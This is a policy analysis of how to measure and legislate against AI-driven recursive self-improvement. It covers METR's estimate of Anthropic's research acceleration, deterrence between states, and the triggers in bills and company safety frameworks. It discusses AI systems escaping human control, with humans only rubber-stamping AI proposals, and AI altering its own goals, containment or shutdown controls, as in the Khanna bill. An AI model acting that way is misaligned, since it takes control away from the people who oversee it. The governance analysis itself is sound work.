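A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty gets half the answers right. If its ability is 2 units higher, it gets 88%, at 4 units 98%, and at 6 units 99.8%. (The published index uses a different scale.) Each step is the same gain in ability, but the last adds less than two percentage points to the score. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered is therefore a poor measure of how much better the newest one is, and this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment and colleagues likewise warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

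METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Answering some of the few questions that models still get wrong is a big advance if those questions are much harder than the rest, but a small one if they are only slightly harder. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

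When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

An observer who saw only the public models could have drawn a different conclusion. Mowshowitz argues that those models alone would fit a single jump in ability when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its line of larger models, with no change in the pace before or after. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation hard to defend. This matters for the second part of Anthropic's threshold, because a company can make a one-off gain from a larger model without its research speeding up any further.

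But the data may contain both a jump and an acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different selections of models. A jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fit the points quite well.

| Method | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
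| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| Estimate before the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay's jump followed by a steeper trend | 1.63 |

Most of these figures are below two. But METR considered other evidence as well as the index, and most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anyone who thinks Anthropic has crossed the line has to give weight to that judgement, which rests partly on evidence the public cannot see.

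### The choice of baseline

On METR's chart, as dprkay reads it, Anthropic's index is rising by about 29 points a year. A baseline of 14 points a year gives an acceleration factor of 2.07, which puts Anthropic over the line, while a baseline of 15 gives 1.93, which does not. The people who choose the baseline can therefore decide the outcome without disputing the company's present pace.

There are several reasonable baselines. Suppose the index rose by 12 points in one year and 16 in the next, before AI helped much. A later annual gain of 29 points would be more than double the average of 14, but only 1.8 times the gain in the faster year. Anthropic's policy calls for comparison with the fastest sustained rate, which is the stricter test. METR mainly compared against the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. A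 doubling on METR's comparison is therefore not necessarily a doubling under the policy.

Another choice is whether to compare a company with its own past or with the industry. The blogger nostalgebraist discussed this after METR's assessment appeared, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread begun that year. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That acceleration came from OpenAI. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

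nostalgebraist asks why the second doubling should not have the same cause as the first. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were not good enough in 2024 to help much. Anthropic may simply have been late in applying large-scale reinforcement learning to reasoning. If so, Anthropic would be running at twice its own earlier pace but only somewhat faster than OpenAI had been for more than a year, and automated research would not be the main cause.

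METR accepts part of this. It thinks that in late 2025 AI was probably not the only important cause of the acceleration, but that by October 2026 it had become the main one. This could be true even if a new training method started the acceleration, because the gains from that method might have faded without AI's help. The argument against nostalgebraist's reading is therefore about what has sustained the faster pace, and METR's best evidence on that is not public. Davidson adds that sceptics who think the pace rose because research became easier must also expect future research effort to achieve more.

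### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's figure of about 80% for AI's share would leave AI's own contribution short of a doubling. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI's part of it is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. Anthropic would be below a threshold that required AI by itself to double the pace of progress. But the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, and 80% clearly meets that condition.

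The 80% figure is a subjective judgement. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster, which removed one rival explanation for the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

The share of code that AI writes is a simpler figure that officials could use, but it tracks the speed of research poorly. At Anthropic that share had already reached 80% by May, yet in August the company still believed that its research was not going twice as fast. Research could also become several times faster while the share rose only from 80% to 95%, and after that the share could barely rise further.

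Staff surveys have a different weakness. The 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a survey of model use, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

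It is also unclear what a multiple of productivity means. Redwood Research suggests that a claim of fourfold acceleration holds only if Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one with no AI in which every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour, including in meetings. Producing four times as much code is a much weaker achievement, and an employee answering a survey could have either in mind.

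### What the public cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR disclosed that the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are much of what an official would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

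Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR was dependent on Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. None of this shows that the assessment is wrong, but a regulator would not normally let the company it inspects decide what to publish.

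A government could remove most of these restrictions on its own territory. It could require companies to hand over the data and require its inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential, as bank supervisors do. Following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. So far the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

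More access would not settle everything. METR had seen the redacted evidence and wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, leaving both its own researchers and Anthropic's significantly uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding important despite its limits, but says it makes the question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement more pressing. Inspectors can't answer that question by collecting more data.

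METR was much clearer about full automation. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that this might come soon. An inspector in October could therefore have ruled out an intelligence recursion with some confidence, while remaining unsure whether progress had doubled. This favours a bright line at full autonomy, although the advantage would shrink as a laboratory approached the line and its human reviewers did less.

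### How long detection takes

METR's review of the July models came out 113 days after 15 July. In the earlier worked example, a government needed about four months to detect a crossing, decide on a response and carry it out. Finding out what had probably happened at a single cooperative company took nearly all of those four months. A permanent team of inspectors should be faster, because METR had to arrange access and devise its methods from scratch, and did not start work at Anthropic until 12 August.

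An acceleration threshold has a delay built into it as well, because nobody can measure a pace from one model. Suppose officials compare the past 12 months with the baseline, and progress suddenly becomes three times as fast. After t months, the average pace over the past year is

(12 − t + 3t) / 12,

and this reaches 2 only when t is 6. By then AI has made 18 months of ordinary progress since the change. A shorter period would give an earlier alarm, but one unusually good model could then set it off.

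Anthropic's policy deals with the delay by counting a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. In principle, this gives warning before the doubling happens. But that warning depends on a forecast rather than a measurement, and a company that doesn't want to cross the line can honestly choose a forecast that is cautious about predicting a doubling.

### The view from abroad

For a foreign government the first difficulty is getting any evidence at all. The checklist for deterrence that Abecassis drew up for MIRI has seven conditions, and the first three concern the line itself:

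1. The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

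Abecassis uses the example of American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which largely meet the conditions that concern the line. China would have to cross the line to carry out a large-scale attack on the island. Satellites would detect the fleet, and both sides know what counts as an invasion, even though Washington leaves its response ambiguous.

A line at fully autonomous AI research does worse. It fails the first condition because a rival might reach the forbidden outcome, a decisive advantage or an AI that nobody controls, while a few people still approve the work. Monitoring the line requires knowing how people and AI divide the research inside a building. The line is the easiest to communicate, since "no people in the research" is short and simple, but the two governments would still have to agree on what counts as meaningful involvement.

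A foreign government could consider other lines:

| Line | Can the rival get the result without crossing it? | Can outsiders monitor it? | Can governments state it clearly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous research | Yes, by keeping people nominally involved | Only with detailed inside knowledge | Yes, apart from borderline cases |
| Progress at twice the old pace | Yes, if it advances more slowly | Hard even for invited experts | Only with an agreed baseline |
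| A very large AI data centre | Perhaps, with much better algorithms | Largely, from satellites and chip sales | Yes, as a number |

Data centres are the easiest of these to watch, which is why Abecassis prefers lines based on hardware. But a government learns much less from watching them about whether the research is dangerous. It would have to treat a large amount of harmless computing as a violation, or permit so much computing that a dangerous project could also stay within the limit.

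Nuclear activity is easier to monitor than AI development. Reactors and enrichment plants are specialised buildings, seismometers can detect a nuclear test from other continents, and inspectors can weigh and sample uranium. States have still missed things, such as the extent of Iraq's enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War. A data centre running autonomous AI researchers may look the same from above as one running AI that answers customers' questions.

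In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold argues that this makes two kinds of error likely. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and begin sabotage. Or American spies might miss a new model architecture, and the United States would do nothing while China pulled ahead.

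Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. The first is that chips, computing power and data centres are weak proxies for progress, which can also come from new algorithms, new architectures or more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent considerably less on its R1 model, released in January 2025, than American developers had spent on comparable systems. After the release, senior American policymakers said they were surprised.

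Arnold's second reason is speed, since a breakthrough might pass before a rival understood it. The third is that the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spies have to cover all of them, and the obstacles differ by country. American companies have had lax security, while Chinese ones work closely with a government that can watch people more freely. China publishes more of its models, which helps outsiders, but METR's work at Anthropic shows how far a company's internal models can differ from its public ones.

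The fourth reason is that a rival cannot tell whether a spy is monitoring its progress or stealing its technology, since an agent who finds out how close the rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. Anthropic's redactions are a mild case of the same problem. The company withheld evidence of its acceleration because the evidence could help competitors accelerate, and it would have a much stronger reason to withhold it from Chinese inspectors.

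### False alarms

Some numbers can show how much the errors matter. Suppose that in any given month there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a recursion. Analysts notice 80% of real recursions, but in 10% of ordinary months they also see one that isn't there. Over 1,000 such months they would raise

- 40 correct alarms, from the 50 months with a recursion
- 95 false alarms, from the 950 months without one.

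Only about 30% of the alarms would be real. That might be enough to justify asking the other government for an explanation, but far too little to justify a missile strike. If inspections reduced false alarms from 10% of ordinary months to 1%, about 81% of the alarms would be real.

A government that waits for better evidence may wait too long, and Arnold thinks this could push states to attack early. Each side knows that the other might strike if it suspected a breakthrough, which gives both a reason to strike first. States could add to the confusion with disinformation. A country close to superintelligence would want to appear further behind than it was, and its rival, knowing this, would have less reason to believe reassuring news.

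Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of the problem. They wanted states to learn to tell destabilising projects from ordinary services, and suggested that AI could eventually help with verification once development needed less hardware in one place. Arnold replies that the AI tools for this don't exist yet and may not arrive until after AI has passed the thresholds they are supposed to monitor.

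### Threats and inspections

Inspections would help a great deal, but a state has to persuade its rival to accept them. Abecassis finds MAIM circular because it relies on the threat of sabotage to win that acceptance. The rival has little reason to fear sabotage, and so little reason to let inspectors in, unless the other state can already tell without inspections when the line has been crossed. A state that could do that would hardly need inspections.

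Abecassis considers a way a state could escape the circle, which is to threaten attacks on AI projects that are not dangerous, or on targets unrelated to AI, unless a rival opens its laboratories. The state would not have to monitor a line to do this, but such a policy appears to have no precedent, and states have good reason to resist blackmail. If the rival gave in, the threatening state would still have to wonder whether it was seeing everything.

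The line could also be drawn at refusing inspections, since a refusal is easy to see. But an innocent state may refuse in order to protect its commercial and military secrets. In 2003 the United States cited Iraq's incomplete cooperation with weapons inspectors as a ground for war, but found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion.

A more promising reply is that states can build up verification in steps. Without seeing inside a laboratory, they can already count large data centres and follow much of the trade in advanced chips, and they could agree to report their biggest sites to each other. Once the reports proved accurate, each side might allow visits to check what the hardware was doing, and later let inspectors question staff about how much of the research was done by AI. Each stage would supply some of the evidence needed to negotiate the next, so no state would have to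 threaten an attack over a line it could not monitor.

Nuclear arms control developed in roughly this way. The first American and Soviet agreements to limit strategic weapons, in 1972, relied on each side's own satellites and other technical means to verify compliance. The two countries did not agree to extensive inspections of each other's missile sites until the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

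That took 15 years. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, so there may be time for the first stage or two. A foreign government would then know where the large clusters of chips are and who owns them, but it would still have to guess how much of the research humans were doing.

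## How laws and proposals word the trigger

A government can inspect AI laboratories in its own country, but a statute has to specify what inspectors should look for. Several recent American bills specify an ability or an activity, such as automating AI research. The laws already in force in Europe and California instead set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model.

Two hypothetical labs help in comparing the wordings. In the assisted lab, AI writes most of the code, but people choose the experiments, study the results and decide what to train next. In the sign-off lab, AI does all of this, and a few employees approve its proposals without examining them. A trigger meant to stop a recursion should apply to the sign-off lab but not to the assisted lab, unless lawmakers have deliberately set it earlier to gain warning time.

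### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that mainly targets superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's early summary of their plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Today's models already match skilled people at many tasks, so dropping "match" narrows the ban considerably. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that Britain also has a bill against superintelligent AI.

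The American bill would also ban systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, because a government that waited for superintelligence itself would act too late. According to the text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six. The ban covers use inside a company as well as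 release to the public, which matters because recursive self-improvement would take place inside a company.

This wording would cover the sign-off lab because the trigger depends on what the system can do, regardless of how many employees sign the proposals. That is an advantage over a line at "no human involvement", which a company can avoid by keeping people in the process as a formality.

But the wording probably covers the assisted lab too. A model that only writes code is outside the definition if "automate" means automating the whole research process, but nearly every good coding model is inside it if automating part of the process is enough. The sponsors seem to favour the broader reading. They said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the models the leading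 companies already sell. Lawyers could argue over whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

The penalties make the ambiguity more serious. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason points out that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer at the assisted lab would have to guess which reading a court would adopt. A university that had downloaded a capable model to study it might have to guess too, since the bill forbids possession and the ability comes with the model.

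Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. That answers the charge that the bill is against AI in general, but Reason's criticism concerns the most capable models. The sponsors could reply more directly that they do want to stop those models. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, letting them go further is irresponsible. On that view the broad wording is deliberate, but then the precursor rule hardly works as a threshold. Companies would already have crossed it on the day it became law, and officials could not use it to tell a dangerous new development from what already existed.

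Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even one lasting years, may be needed. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes making the ban permanent and having one country impose it alone. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

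A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would do the measuring, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. It would also monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would submit their plans before development and need approval before public deployment. The power to remove a capability suggests a milder remedy than prosecution. But the ability to automate research would be difficult to remove because, as MIRI noted when it considered a similar line, it is largely the same skill as writing good software.

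Lawmakers could exempt the assisted lab by writing "fully automate", but they would then have to either drop "greatly accelerate" or put a number on it. Dropping it would leave full autonomy as the only threshold, which may come too late. A number would require a baseline and a standard of proof, which were the central issues in the dispute over Anthropic's own threshold.

### Narrower bans on self-improvement

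In early November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement. He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. According to Reason, he explained the idea by pointing the interviewer to the larger bill. But that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

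How the skinny bill would treat the two laboratories therefore depends on its definition of RSI, which Casar has not yet given. If it used the larger bill's precursor trait, it would treat both laboratories as that bill does. Reason explains RSI as AI that "iteratively designs and builds better AI". Under that definition, the assisted lab could argue that its people do the designing and AI is one of their tools. The sign-off lab would struggle to make that argument.

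Representative Ro Khanna announced another bill in September, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports, from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, that the bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve" or alter their basic goals, their containment or their shutdown controls "on their own". Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls the ban temporary. It would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

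This wording probably wouldn't cover the assisted lab, because its model doesn't change anything without people. The sign-off lab is a harder case, because if "on their own" applies to self-improvement as well as to the changes in goals and controls, the company could say that an employee approved every step. The phrase "recursively self-improve" may also fail to cover the usual form of recursion, in which AI systems build a successor and the older model may stay exactly as it was. A court could read the phrase to include successors, but it would be better to say so in the statute. The Beijing scientists avoided the problem in 2024 by including AI that builds a new system of similar or greater ability.

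Khanna's enforcement plan is stronger than the definition. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, which would license the training and deployment of models. The auditors could see whether employees read the proposals they approve and test them with deliberately flawed ones. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties. Removing a safeguard is a definite act, so prosecutors could prove it without measuring how far research has been automated.

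| Proposal | Who decides, and what follows | Assisted lab | Sign-off lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor trait in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new department monitors; prison or a "corporate death penalty" | Probably banned | Banned |
| Casar's "skinny bill" on RSI | Not yet specified | Depends on the definition | Probably banned |
| Human Control Over AI Act | A new agency with auditors in each laboratory; a ban until it gives approval | Probably allowed | Open to dispute if people approve each step |

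A less ambitious House bill, the bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, has no trigger. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, track AI self-improvement. The office of Rep. Whitesides, one of the sponsors, presents the bill as a response to the employees' statement on pacing automated AI development, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. The bill would not stop either laboratory, but it could give regulators a public baseline that no company had chosen. A ban on "greatly" accelerated research would need such a baseline.

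### Training compute

The laws now in force avoid most of these disputes by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model, a number the developer can estimate in advance and record afterwards. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Sanders and Casar's bill also uses 10²⁵ as the threshold for its temporary pause on advanced AI.

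| Law or bill | Compute line | Who measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The developer, who must notify the European Commission within two weeks | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, plus the revenue test for the main duties | The developer | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
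| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶, plus the revenue test | The developer | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ or more | A new department | Stop development until the department has staff and clear rules, then obtain a charter |

The EU law and the American bill use the same number but attach very different consequences to it. In Europe, a developer that passes 10²⁵ has to notify the Commission and do safety work, but can go on training. It can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, but only because of the risk the model poses, and passing the compute threshold isn't enough. Under the American bill, the developer would have to stop training. Neither of the two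 state laws includes anything like a halt.

None of these thresholds distinguishes the assisted lab from the sign-off lab, because both would use large models and the number of operations in a training run doesn't depend on who planned it. The 10²⁵ threshold also gives little warning. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed it by early 2023, and every leading developer has followed. When one of them removes people from its research, its models will have been over the threshold for years, so the change won't trigger anything new.

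Recursive self-improvement might begin without a large training run. Ten thousand AI systems doing research would use a great deal of computing, but for reasoning and experiments, many of them small. The laws count the computing used to train a particular model. SB 53 closes one loophole by including later fine-tuning in the total, but it doesn't count the computing a model uses once it is running.

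The revenue test can also miss a laboratory that has plenty of money but no sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 and had no product. Such a company could run a sign-off lab with only the lighter duties that SB 53 places on smaller frontier developers, unless it belonged to a group whose combined revenue passed the test. The test does spare small companies from paperwork, and today's largest developers are well above it.

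European law may also constrain a model less if its developer uses it only internally. The AI Act mainly governs models that a company places on the market, and one of its recitals exempts some purely internal uses. The recitals do list models "training other models" among the systemic risks, but a developer could argue that a model it used only for its own research was never on the market. California's law covers internal use better, since it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

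### Why a fixed number drifts

Even if 10²⁵ was a sensible number when European legislators agreed on it in 2023, it means something different now. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier example of an ordinary year's progress. A model that once took 10²⁵ operations then takes

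10²⁵ / 3ᵗ

after t years. After three years, that is about 3.7 × 10²³, or one twenty-seventh of the original amount. A developer could build a model as capable as the ones the legislators had in mind and stay far below their line. A model just under the line would be about as capable as one that would have needed 27 times the limit in 2023.

Chips also get cheaper, so more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations for ordinary products. The threshold therefore misses small models that have become dangerous and covers large ones that nobody worries about any more.

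EU law lets the Commission amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then normally have three months to object. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

These procedures could keep up with the ordinary pace of progress, at which a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about 25 months, but they would be too slow for recursive self-improvement. Forethought notes that progress from software alone would not have to wait for more chips to be made. If software progress became eight times faster, the central guess in the Forethought model, the tenfold gain would take about three months. A compute threshold could then become mostly meaningless before Parliament and the Council had finished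 considering the latest amendment to it.

A threshold low enough to be safe would also cover many harmless projects. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for a good AI chip of 2023, 1,000 chips need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁵ operations but only 11 days to reach 3.7 × 10²³. A threshold at the lower level would apply to university departments and ordinary companies.

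Compute still works well as a filter. It lets a regulator easily find the few dozen developers worth watching, and developers know before training whether they will cross the threshold. Such a crude measure is easier to defend when crossing the threshold has minor consequences. If a law requires only reports and safety tests, a company whose harmless project crosses it loses some staff time. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, the same project would be stopped for as long as it took to set up a government department.

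### A line at the chips

MIRI's Abecassis would set the trigger earlier than any of these laws do, at the manufacture of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres. MAIM would let states develop advanced AI up to a danger point and deter them from passing it, but Abecassis wants deterrence that MIRI describes as forestalling advanced AI development "altogether".

Drawing the line at chip manufacturing has practical advantages. A few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, so a government would have far fewer sites to watch than if it followed every research team. It would also have more time to act, because a chip factory takes years to build and its chips then have to go into a data centre before anyone can train a model on them.

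But a limit on new chips does nothing about the millions already in use, which is why the limit on concentration matters. On the same assumptions about chip speed, a cap of 1,000 chips in one place would stretch a run of 10²⁶ operations to nearly eight years. Developers could try to link many small sites, so inspectors would also have to watch the network connections. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep AI abilities at the same level, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a ceiling that came down over time.

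Neither the assisted lab nor the sign-off lab could operate at the frontier under such a regime. Abecassis intends this result, but acknowledges that it would mean "delaying some other benefits of advanced AI". A strict cap could delay medical research and many other uses unrelated to automated AI research. Governments would have to accept those losses before they had any proof that a recursion was near.

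States seem unlikely to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects soon. Abecassis asks why they have not already done so, beyond restricting chip exports, and suggests studying what would change their minds. A threshold based on chips is much easier to monitor than one based on automated research, but a government has to be worried much earlier to want it. By the time it is worried enough, the chips may already be in place.

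### Thresholds that companies write themselves

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including any thresholds they use. Officials can therefore see any thresholds a company has set for itself.

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The framework gives two signs of this: an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, and a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI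 would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The assisted lab would probably be at High. The sign-off lab would be at Critical if its AI was better than human scientists. If its AI was only about as good as they are, and a shortage of chips held progress to three times the old pace, the lab might not meet OpenAI's test even though people had stopped doing the research. The speed test also takes time to apply. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm a fivefold acceleration, AI would advance as much in those months as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace, which is a quarter of the five years between the line and the danger in the earlier worked example.

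The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for acceleration and another for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if developers can use it, or have used it, to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. The automation test resembles the precursor trait in the Sanders–Casar bill because it depends on what the model can do, not on whether the company still employs the team. But it is much more precise, and it would not apply to the assisted lab. The main response to either level is stronger security and safeguards.

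The companies disagree about how much acceleration is alarming. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have named a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold increase. The three companies also measure the increase against different periods.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. If that framework includes a promise to halt, California can enforce it, even though the state never had the votes to legislate such a requirement itself. However, the company can change the promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its rule about stopping. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

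### Calls to limit self-improvement

The international statements of autumn 2026 define their triggers less fully than the bills do. The leaders who called for a new United Nations body in September left its capability thresholds for later agreement. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wanted them to go further. Its policy director, Mark Brakel, welcomed the leaders' admission that companies cannot manage the risks alone. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he asked countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had already made the same appeal.

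"Limit the use of" could mean almost any restriction, such as a cap on how much research a company hands to AI, a waiting period between models, or a ban. To comply, the assisted lab might only have to slow down a little, or it might have to close its main research programme. Brakel also asked for investment in technology that verifies how chips are being used, to support a future agreement that includes the United States and China. That request is much more concrete, and governments could begin the work without first agreeing on what RSI is.

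On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of the British parliament that nations must "draw a line in the sand". *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he described RSI as systems that "could build themselves without human control". He proposed the principle that humans must always keep control over AI. The sign-off lab would break that principle in substance, but its owners could point to every approval and claim to have kept it.

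Burnham relied on research by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete unaided was doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Those figures are good evidence that AI is becoming more capable of acting alone, but they don't show how close it is to running AI research, since it is much easier to tell whether an AI has broken into a computer system than whether it has chosen a good research direction.

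The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is trying to supply the missing definition. In August it began a project on recursive self-improvement (RSI) with the Future of Life Institute, funded by an $875,000 grant. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The think tank expects RSI to come from many improvements that build on each other, in the models, their tools and the systems that coordinate groups of agents, rather than from a single breakthrough. In the same announcement, a representative of the Future of Life Institute predicted that RSI would compress years of AI development into days. Both could be right if the improvements build up slowly and then accelerate.

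Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, has begun a series on how to tell routine AI development from true RSI. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations is promising because the same model can be harmless in one set-up and dangerous in another. A model that suggests code to an engineer has the same abilities as a copy with permission to start training runs, spend the company's computing budget and replace itself with the result. The precursor trait in the Sanders–Casar bill does not distinguish between them. A rule about configurations could separate them by what the company allows the model to do, much of which an inspector could check from access permissions and logs. The rule would still have to deal with the sign-off lab, where the permission formally belongs to an employee who never refuses.

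## Graded criteria and graded responses

A government needs much weaker evidence to inspect a domestic company than to attack another country. It can therefore take mild measures while the evidence is weak and reserve severe ones for when the evidence is strong, instead of waiting for a single threshold that would justify them all.

### Several points of action

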